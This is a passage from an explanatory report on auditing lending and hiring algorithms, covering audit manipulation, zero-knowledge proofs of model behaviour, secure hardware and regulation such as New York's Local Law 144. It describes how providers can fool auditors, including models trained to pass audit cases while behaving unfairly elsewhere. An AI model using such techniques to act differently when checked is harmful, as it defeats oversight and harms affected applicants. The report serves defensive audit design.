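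Putting the check questions in the smaller group should help more. The provider needs the fewest alterations if it changes answers there, and 26 alterations are a much larger share of that group's 3,038 posts than of all posts. On these figures, 50 check questions drawn only from the smaller group would detect the manipulation about 29% of the time. The provider could respond by altering answers in the larger group, but it would need about ten times as many alterations.

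### A worked example

Suppose Wilk's bank approves 60% of applicants from the rest of the city and 40% of those from her district, a gap of 0.20. The tolerance is 0.10, and the two groups are equal in size. The auditor reads 4,000 answers, including 20 to check questions, and the bank fails to recognise a check question with probability 0.8.

In an ordinary audit, each group has 2,000 cases. The bank has to hide 0.10 of its gap, so it alters 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 answers, or 5% of the total. The chance that the check questions reveal this is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.05)^20, or about 56%.

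Under the protocol, the auditor draws her 4,000 cases from 20,000, and the bank wants to be 95% sure of passing. Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough for this:

m = (d − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

Here d is the true gap in the full set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, γ is the safety margin, and δ is the risk of failing that the bank accepts, which is 0.05.

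| | Ordinary audit | Hidden-audit-set protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the bank must decide | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Cases in each group | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Gap to hide | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safety margin | None | 0.066 |
| Altered answers | 200 | 1,662 |
| Share of answers altered | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Chance of detection with 20 check questions | 56% | 75% |

The number of alterations rises more than eightfold, but detection improves much less because it depends on the share of answers altered, not their number. Without the safety margin, the bank would alter 1,000 of the 20,000 answers, which is again 5%, and the chance of detection would again be 56%. The whole improvement therefore comes from the margin. Making the agreed set larger while reading the same 4,000 answers would add very little.

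The 75% chance of detection is also optimistic. Godinot and colleagues write in their summary that a provider must falsify many more answers, but their theorem proves only that 1,662 alterations are enough. The bank may need fewer, because the theorem uses a cautious bound on how much a sample can differ from the full set. A standard approximation suggests that a margin of about 0.023 would give the bank a 95% chance of meeting the tolerance. The bank would then alter about 1,230 answers, and the auditor would detect this about 64% of the time.

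In the ordinary audit, the bank is certain to meet the tolerance and has a 44% chance of escaping detection. Under the protocol, its best chance of doing both is about 35%. An auditor could achieve more by increasing the check questions in an ordinary audit from 20 to 34, which would raise the chance of detection to 75%. The choice between the protocol and a longer ordinary audit depends on whether extra check questions are hard to get.

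The protocol has a clearer advantage against the tactic Meta used. Suppose the bank really does lend to the people in the audit, so its answers to the auditor are true, but it changes nothing for anyone else. Check questions are then weak evidence, because the bank can say that it reconsidered those files. But each decision it changes now costs it money. It could pass an ordinary audit by making 200 loans it would otherwise have refused, while under the protocol it would need to make more than 1,000.

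Passing the audit still doesn't show how the bank treats applicants outside the agreed set. The bank knows all 20,000 cases, and if they don't resemble its real applicants, it can treat the two groups differently. Godinot and colleagues call their protocol a proof of concept. In a stronger version, the auditor could run her own encrypted cases through the model, so she and the bank wouldn't need to agree on a set. However, this is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

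### Knowledge the provider doesn't have

An auditor who knows roughly what honest answers look like can also check whether the bank's answers are believable as a whole. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suppose she has her own set of cases with known correct outcomes. She accepts the provider as honest only if its answers disagree with those outcomes no more often than a good model's would. Altering answers to close a gap usually makes them less accurate, so she notices if the provider alters too many.

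The auditor must keep her set secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and honest whenever such answers exist. The method therefore doesn't protect a regulator who tests banks on a well-known public dataset. It also fails if the auditor's own outcomes show no gap between the groups, because altering answers to look fair then makes them look more honest too.

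Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict from Minnesota census data whether people had jobs, and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. Providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the auditor's set from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, recognising smiles. In the other three, providers could still hide some of the gap.

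Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models rarely make mistakes and the auditor can be strict. Lending is more like the other three settings. Nobody can predict repayment very accurately, so an auditor has to tolerate many honest errors, and a bank can hide dishonest ones among them. She also can't know whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. For loans, private knowledge of outcomes is probably a useful extra check but a poor main defence.

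The manipulation methods in these experiments were adapted from standard techniques for making models fairer. A bank that can fake a fair result this way could use much the same calculation to make its real decisions fairer, if it accepted the loss of accuracy.

### Comparing the audit with real decisions

The most direct defence is to compare what the provider tells the auditor with what it tells the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes using a platform's public interface as the trusted source. Such comparisons have revealed discrepancies between TikTok's official data feed for researchers and the app that users see. The method assumes that the platform doesn't also tailor its public interface to the auditor, so the auditor should collect what ordinary users see on their own devices rather than logging in from the regulator's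 office.

A bank has no public interface that displays its decisions, but it sends letters. Wilk and her neighbours can give the auditor their letters and files, and the bank can't alter letters it has already sent. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, since people with a grievance are more likely to come forward, so their letters would give a poor estimate of the gap. The letters can still serve as check questions, which don't need to be typical.

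Refused applicants from Wilk's district are better to use for check questions than typical applicants, because the bank can reduce its gap only by turning refusals in her district into approvals, or approvals elsewhere into refusals. In the worked example, only 2,400 of the 4,000 audited files are of these two kinds, and the bank altered 200 of them, or 8.3%. Twenty check questions, ten of each kind, would expose the bank about 75% of the time in an ordinary audit. This matches the protocol's figure without cryptography, provided the bank doesn't recognise the files any more often.

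Gathering real decisions takes effort, and providers may resist. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the preliminary finding that neither company had given researchers adequate access even to public data. A regulator with legal powers can instead demand a bank's decision records and check that they are genuine by comparing a few hundred of them with customers' letters. A provider that refuses to share its model might also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that one committed model made both the decisions given to the auditor and those given to customers. None of this helps if the auditor is working with the provider. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) says that earlier work on manipulated audits has left this threat aside by treating the auditor as trusted.

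Even if the bank answers the auditor honestly, the audit describes only the model that produced those answers. The bank could restore the postcode deduction a week later. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows that, after any audit of limited size, a strategic company can always get away with some unfairness. Auditing more cases and setting a tighter tolerance reduce the amount but never eliminate it. An auditor who keeps collecting letters after the audit might notice the change, because the bank would then be refusing people whose files it had approved during the audit.

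## Proving facts about a model that stays secret

To make sure that Dorota Wilk's bank doesn't switch models after an audit, an auditor could inspect the model and monitor its use, but the bank regards the model as a trade secret. Cryptography lets the bank publicly commit to a model without revealing it, and then prove particular facts about it.

### Sealed boxes and a balance

Suppose the bank claims that its scorecard treats all neighbourhoods alike. For each neighbourhood, it puts one marble per deducted point into an opaque box, seals the box and leaves it with a notary. The sealed boxes are a commitment, meaning that the bank can no longer change the number of marbles in each box and nobody else can see it.

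A bank employee then puts two boxes on a balance while the notary watches. If the pans stay level, the bank deducts the same number of points in both districts, and the notary still doesn't know whether that number is 0 or 60. In fact, the box for Wilk's district holds 60 marbles, so its pan would sink and the notary would know that the claim was false. The weighing works like a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret.

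Software does the same with arithmetic. To commit to its points table, the bank combines the table with a long random number, runs the result through a function that produces a short string, and publishes the string. Finding a second table that gives the same string would take more computing power than anyone has. The random number keeps outsiders from finding the table by guessing likely ones and checking them against the string.

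The proof has to convince someone who can't redo the calculation. Many systems translate the calculation into polynomials, because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker picks one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible points at random, a false calculation has at most about one chance in 18 trillion of matching the true one there, so the checker needs to test only a few points. The bank adds random numbers to hide the values that would reveal its secret.

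### Proving where an explanation came from

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to the explanation of a single decision. It responds to the warning by Bordt and colleagues that a provider has a motive to give explanations nobody can contest. Keeping the model secret makes this easier, because the provider can make a decision with one model and explain it with another.

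Their system uses LIME, a popular method that explains a decision by testing variations of the case. For Wilk, LIME would create 300 random variants of her file, record the model's decision on each, and fit a simple weighted sum of the factors that roughly reproduces those decisions. The five factors with the largest weights would become her explanation. The bank and Wilk would go through four steps:

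1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes commitments to the model's parameters and to a secret random number. The model's general structure is public. The settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
2. Wilk sends her file and a random number of her own. The two random numbers together determine the 300 variants, so neither side can pick variants that give a convenient result.
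3. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the committed model produced the decisions on her file and on all the variants, that the variants came from the two random numbers, that the fitted sum is close to the best possible one, and that the listed factors really have the largest weights.
4. Wilk's software checks the proof against the published commitments. She never sees the model.

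Yadav and colleagues tested this on neural networks with two layers of 16 units. Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. The version they favour averaged 1.17 minutes per proof, so proofs for the 9,000 applications that Wilk's bank refused in one month would keep one such server busy for just over a week. The models were tiny, and larger ones would take longer.

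LIME gives an empty explanation if every variant gets the same decision, because there are then no differences for the fitted sum to explain. Yadav and colleagues therefore also built a version that first finds a nearby case with the opposite outcome and explains the decisions around that case. The extra step raised the average time to 4.85 minutes.

With this system, the bank couldn't write "income" in the letter when the postcode was at the top of the list. It also couldn't run LIME on a harmless substitute model, or repeat the random sampling until it got a convenient list. The system is weaker against incomplete reasons than against these wrong ones, since a list of five factors leaves out the sixth. It doesn't address false claims of fairness or human review.

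### Proving a ceiling on unfairness

Wilk's neighbours would want proof that the bank's model is fair to their district. The obvious method is to run the committed model on thousands of test cases and prove every run, but this is slow for large models and covers only those cases. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid running the model by calculating an upper limit on the gap between two groups. They use the model's parameters and two facts about each input factor: how far apart the groups' averages are, and how far any individual is from their own group's average. Public statistics, such as census data, could supply these facts.

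The formula is short for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

gap ≤ 0.25 × |w · δ| + 0.5 × (|w| · Δ)

Here w lists the weights, δ the differences between the groups' averages, and Δ the largest individual distances. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The number 0.25 is the steepest slope of the curve that converts totals into scores.

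Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8. On the model's scale, the two groups' averages differ by 0.3 for income and 0.1 for length of employment, and individuals differ from their group's average by up to 2 and 1.5. The first part of the formula is 0.25 × (0.36 + 0.08) = 0.11, and the second is 0.5 × (2.4 + 1.2) = 1.8, so the ceiling on the gap in approval rates is 1.91. The largest possible gap is 1, which occurs when the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so this ceiling doesn't rule out any possible gap.

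A measured gap describes a particular set of cases, while a bound limits how large the gap could be, much as a car's top speed limits how fast it could be driven. A car with a top speed of 40 km/h can't break a limit of 50, but a top speed of 180 doesn't show how fast the driver actually went.

Zhang and colleagues calculated their bound for 18 models, and it exceeded 1 every time. The table shows six of these models, the least fair and the fairest from each of three sets.

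| Task and type of model | Measured gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression, least fair | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Income, logistic regression, fairest | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| Credit, neural network, least fair | 0.087 | 2,021.59 |
| Credit, neural network, fairest | 0.014 | 301.22 |
| Reoffending, neural network, least fair | 0.249 | 172.99 |
| Reoffending, neural network, fairest | 0.000 | 9.95 |

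The ceilings are highest for neural networks because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer, and the excess accumulates across layers. Zhang and colleagues call tight bounds an open problem. They suggest using the ceiling as a score for comparing models of the same structure, since on each dataset lower ceilings went with smaller gaps. Even then the score is a rough guide, because on the income data one neural network had a measured gap 93% smaller than another's but a ceiling only 4% lower.

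The formula limits the difference in average scores, not in approval rates, and a tighter bound wouldn't change that. If everyone in Wilk's district scores 0.49, everyone elsewhere scores 0.51 and the bank approves scores of at least 0.50, the averages differ by only 0.02, but the bank refuses everyone in the district and approves everyone elsewhere.

FairZK's main achievement is speed. On one processor core of a laptop, it produced a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The proof was 1,175 megabytes and took about 16 seconds to check. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier paper's estimates that, for a model about that size, proving every individual run would take 6,227 days, and that the earlier paper's own method, which proves only a sample, would take 115 days. But a fast proof would do little for the neighbours if the ceiling it proves doesn't rule anything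 out.

### Proving a measured gap

A regulator would learn more from a proof of the gap itself, and such proofs are already practical for small models. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression with four factors on real American mortgage applications from 2022. They then proved its demographic parity gap between white and non-white applicants on 32,768 applications. The gap was 0.062, compared with 0.065 for all 102,477 applications set aside for testing. A single large sum overflowed their proof software, so they split the applications into 32 batches. Each batch took about four seconds to prove, and checking all 32 proofs took less than two seconds.

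At first, one batch failed repeatedly because of a single application. Its ratio of loan to property value was more than 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably because the value was a placeholder code left in the data. Uddin and colleagues then limited every factor to a fixed range and published the rule. This cleaning reduced the true gap from 0.091 to 0.065, because the bad row had distorted the model as well as the proof. If the regulator's limit had been 0.08, the model would have failed before the cleaning and passed after it. The regulator should therefore approve such rules before anyone sees the results.

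### Secure hardware as an alternative

The bank could instead run the audit inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran, and the auditor checks the signature. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how outsiders can use such statements to verify that a particular model was run on a particular test and that nobody altered the results.

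Secure hardware runs almost as fast as an ordinary computer, but anyone relying on it must trust the chip's manufacturer, its supply chain and the service that confirms the signatures. Uddin and colleagues mention two known attacks on Intel's version, Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A zero-knowledge proof depends instead on mathematical assumptions and correctly written software.

Nvidia's guarantee for its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the technology company noze. If the bank owns the machine, the organisation with a motive to tamper also has physical access, so an auditor who uses secure hardware should insist on a machine run by someone other than the bank. With that precaution, secure hardware is probably more practical for a large model, while proofs suit small models and audiences who have no reason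 to trust a chip maker.

### Larger models and use outside the laboratory

In April 2026, the paper on grant evaluation described proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. By November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved the complete output of a model with 32 billion parameters, for a text of 4,096 tokens, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Solberg puts the cost of such a proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 9,000 refusals would cost Wilk's bank about $576 a month.

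However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's parameters, a number Wilk's bank would reach in the third month. The system is therefore meant for models whose parameters are already public.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that does hide the parameters. It works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. By default, each proof checks only one token of output, which could be enough for the word "refuse" but not for a letter explaining the refusal.

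Both systems prove facts about a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. In Sable, this version's first choice of next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. A bank would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, since a proof about that version doesn't cover the original.

Faster methods give up some secrecy or certainty. An earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts this to milliseconds by checking only a path through the calculation. The faster method's proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and they include the parameters along that path.

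There is little evidence that these proofs are used outside the laboratory. Lagrange Labs, the company behind a proof system called DeepProve, claims to have generated over 12 million proofs, but that count doesn't show whether any of them concerned a loan, a job or a benefit. Attestable is another commercial launch, but noze reports that outsiders had no way to rerun its published benchmarks as of 12 August. Uddin and colleagues used real applications, but the model was their own and no bank took part. No lender appears to be proving the reasons in its refusal letters yet.

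### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about the committed model doesn't help Wilk if the bank used a different model to refuse her, so each decision needs its own proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which each customer receives a proof that the certified model produced her result. Uddin and colleagues confirmed that a proof made with one version of their model failed when they checked it against another version. The bank must also publish its commitment where everyone can see it, or it could give one to the auditor and another to its customers. Even then, a proof can't show whether an employee reviewed or overruled the model's output, so the auditor still needs the review logs.

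A model can also pass a proved audit and behave differently towards everyone else. Luck and colleagues built decision trees that were over 99% accurate on the audit cases and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. They included the audit cases in the training data with correct answers and surrounded them with near-copies that had wrong answers, so the trees learned to treat the audit cases as exceptions. A similar method produced trees with almost no gap between men and women in the audit and nearly the largest possible gap elsewhere. A proof that the provider had trained its model correctly wouldn't have exposed the deception, because it was in the training data.

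Hiding which answers the auditor reads makes this harder, but Luck and colleagues recommend a simpler defence, in which the provider commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases. In an accuracy audit with 10,000 fresh cases, a model whose error rate exceeds the limit by more than four percentage points would pass less than once in 1,000 audits. FairZK avoids the problem because it uses no test cases, but its ceilings are too high for this to help.

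The data about the applicant can be wrong too. If the bank has the wrong start date for Wilk's job, it can still produce a valid proof that its model rejects the file it holds. She can catch the error if the bank has to send her the data it used along with the proof. She can't easily check what a credit agency supplied, but the agency could sign each record, and the proof could show that the model used the signed version. In a fairness audit, the bank could remove awkward cases before the regulator draws a sample. Uddin and colleagues propose that banks commit to the full set of cases when they file their compulsory reports, before they know which cases the regulator will select.

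An honestly computed explanation can still be uninformative. The bank could commit to a method that compares Wilk only with her neighbours, and then validly prove that income was her weakest factor. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a provider can train a model to make biased decisions while LIME produces innocent explanations of them. They suggest a proof of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The proof shows that the model came from a committed set of training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 16 to 131 seconds for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a check on 512 tokens and after a much longer step to commit to the parameters. Since training data can be rigged, a regulator would also have to ask where the data came from.

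For a single refusal, proving the model's answers to a few specific questions makes more sense than proving a general explanation. Wilk's bank could prove that its scorecard refuses her file in each of the six income bands and approves it with a postcode from across the city. That takes seven runs of the model, compared with 301 for the LIME explanation, and would expose the false reason in her letter. The regulator should choose the questions, because otherwise the bank would prove only the answers that suit it.

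No proof can show that a fairness measure is the right one. Equal approval rates, for example, can hide refusals of reliable borrowers. Asking for several measures makes such refusals harder to hide. For a second measure, Uddin and colleagues proved how closely the model's predicted probabilities matched the recorded outcomes of the same applications. But those outcomes were the lenders' own approvals and refusals, so a model could score well by copying unfair decisions. To detect this, a regulator would need repayment records, which exist only for approved applicants.

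A regulator doesn't have to choose every measure in advance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits once to its model and training data, and auditors can later request proofs of any calculation on them. If Wilk's neighbours persuaded the regulator that approval rates were the wrong measure, the regulator could request a proof for a different one without the bank having to reveal its model.

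## Making audits mandatory, independent and enforceable

All the checks on Dorota Wilk's bank, from paired tests to cryptographic proofs, need the bank to cooperate, whether voluntarily or because someone compels it to. A bank with something to hide won't volunteer, so a legislator who wants it audited has to decide which providers need an audit, who picks and pays the auditor, how much the auditor can see, what the provider must publish, and what happens if the provider fails the audit or lies. New York City made these choices early for hiring software, and several of them turned out badly.

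### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of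 thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

Like any outcome audit, this one can expose a false claim of fairness but doesn't test the reasons given to rejected candidates. It also doesn't cover age or disability.

### Who decides that the law applies

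The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer ranks finalists by a software score weighted at 40%, an interview at 40% and experience at 20%. The tool needs no audit because its score doesn't outweigh the interview. If the score counted for 41% and the interview for 39%, the tool would need one. Only the employer knows which weights it really uses, so outsiders can hardly check the claim about human judgement on which the exemption depends.

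*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the law's first months, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The researchers couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer without a report might use no such tool, or it might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, sent its notices by email, or commissioned an audit and not published the results.

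Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many companies broke it, but it is hard to believe that so few of them use a tool the law covers.

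A better law would require every employer that uses software to assess candidates to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it needs none. A wrong statement would then be a specific false claim by a named person, whereas filing nothing proves nothing. Public bodies could go further without any new law by refusing to buy systems that nobody can audit. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page by the American digital rights group EFF, demands that the systems governments use to make consequential decisions be interpretable, explainable and auditable.

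Illinois and Connecticut chose not to require audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for legally protected groups. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices but lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues. Both approaches give employers a reason to test their tools, and neither depends on whether the software counted for more than the interview. But an outsider may never see the tests unless somebody sues, and a rejected candidate needs some evidence before suing makes sense.

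### What the published audits left out

Even the employers that published audits often revealed little. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the missing answers could often turn an apparent pass under the four-fifths rule into a failure. Suppose another 20 people in their example apply without stating their sex, and the tool rejects them all. If all 20 are women, the tool has selected 40 of 120 women and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67, whereas if all are men it rises to 0.96. An auditor who leaves these people out reports 0.8 and conceals the uncertainty.

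Combining data from different jobs can hide discrimination altogether. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between ratios for one position and ratios for all positions combined, and that the example in the guidance appears to merge data from several employers. In the following invented case, the tool strongly favours men for one job and women for another.

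| Position | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Receptionist | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The measure for tools that score candidates has a similar weakness. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the score that divides the sample in half. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1.0. But the ten highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviews only those ten would then interview no women.

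Good published results are also poor evidence about unreported tools. In the 13 different audit reports the students found, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain this, since those with bad results have good reason not to publish them. Publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination claim, and the law offers employers no protection in return for publishing.

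Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits because the city keeps no public collection of them. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it. A public archive that kept every report in a standard format would solve these problems cheaply. It should also show how many people are missing from the figures and give results for each position with enough applicants.

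### An agency that waited for complaints

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed. She said it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

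In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer.

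The 17 problems are only potential violations. But the sample consisted of companies that researchers and campaigners already knew had published audits, so it left out the employers that published nothing, where one would expect the worst violations.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misdirected and candidates may not know that software rejected them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits of this kind, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain,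 to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national regulator, and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff should help the department find missing and defective audits, but under Local Law 144 it would still have to prove that a tool was covered before punishing an employer for publishing nothing.

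### Who picks and pays the auditor

New York requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or in the audit's outcome. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again next year. Gerchick and colleagues cite warnings about companies capturing their auditors and about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or model gives the best-looking result. Suppose a tool is so close to the four-fifths line that each of five independent samples has an even chance of passing. Without falsifying any data, an auditor who tests all five and reports the best has a 97% chance of reporting a pass.

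The European Union has used two other models. Under the AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance before selling them, a procedure called conformity assessment. Outside bodies will take part mainly for some biometric systems. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

| Choice | Local Law 144 | AI Act, high-risk uses such as credit and hiring | Digital Services Act |
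|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit or assessment | Employers whose tool meets the city's definition | Developers, from December 2027 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Who does it | An auditor chosen by the employer | Usually the developer itself | An auditor chosen by the platform |
| Access | Left to the auditor to arrange | The developer's own; authorities can demand documents | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions |
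| What the public sees | A summary of results | A database entry, not the full assessment | The audit report and the platform's response, minus confidential parts |
| What can follow | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for breaking the rules, but no required result | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines | A written response to the auditor's recommendations, and fines for breaches of the Act |

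Self-assessment is useful for finding honest mistakes, because developers know their own systems best, but it offers little protection against a deceptive justification, because the organisation that gives the false reason also signs the assessment. The Digital Services Act is stricter about independence than New York's law. Under the Act, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the platform still picks the auditor.

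A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund to which all providers contribute. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year pollution experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks of their readings. They reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The checks might work less well for lending, because it is easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to check a bank's reasons for a decision. Even so, I know of no comparable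 evidence in favour of letting companies choose their own auditors.

### Several auditors instead of one

Using many auditors also makes the result depend less on any one of them. Unions, consumer groups and universities could each test a system with their own cases and share only the totals, which would keep applicants' files private. But a provider could bribe or plant some of these auditors, and the others couldn't check their totals without seeing the cases behind them.

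*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, published in October 2026, tests a defence against dishonest auditors. Auditors report in rounds, and if one auditor's new figures don't fit its earlier ones, the others give it less weight. An honest auditor keeps sampling from the same set of cases, so its figures should stay fairly steady, even if its cases are unusual. More familiar methods compare auditors with one another, so they tend to discard honest auditors whose cases are unusual.

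The researchers combined 20 honest auditors with 1 to 19 dishonest ones. In one set of tests, a language model guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with gaps between men and women of 6, 15 and 27 percentage points. All three gaps exceeded the 5-point tolerance, so the right verdict was always "unfair".

| How the auditors' figures were combined | Runs in which an unfair model passed |
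|---|---|
| Simple totals, no defence | 97% |
| Average without the highest and lowest figures | 41% |
| Median | 24% |
| The new defence | 3% |

The new method failed only on the model with the smallest gap, where a slight error changes the verdict. When 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest, that model passed in 20% of runs.

These results depend on three assumptions: someone has vetted the auditors, so that a provider can't enter the same one under many names; dishonest auditors don't coordinate; and the provider answers auditors as it answers everyone else. The second assumption seems the least realistic, because a bank that had corrupted several auditors would have a strong reason to coordinate them. Meta's handling of searches for scam advertisements shows that the third can't be taken for granted either.

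### What the auditor can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice, the auditor may have little choice, because most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's model or training data. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

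*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only submit cases and read the answers will miss too much. It calls for access to the model's internal workings and to material from outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Each kind of access helps expose different false justifications.

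| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Compare groups and run paired tests | False claims of fairness, and some wrong reasons |
| Model internals | Recompute decisions and look for every ground that mattered | Wrong and incomplete reasons |
| Documents, logs and staff | Reconstruct who did what, and when | False claims that a person decided, and whether staff knew a reason was false |

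How much an auditor learns from a model's internals depends on the model. An auditor can settle the matter for Wilk's scorecard by reading its points table. For a language model, Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor will, for now, usually learn more by changing the application than by looking inside the model.

Auditors' access to documents and staff deserves more attention than it gets in the debate about models. An auditor who could interview the lending team's two reviewers and read their logs might find out in an afternoon whether anyone opened Wilk's file. To limit the risk of leaks that worries providers, an auditor can work on the bank's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, without taking away a copy of the model.

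### Records and people inside the organisation

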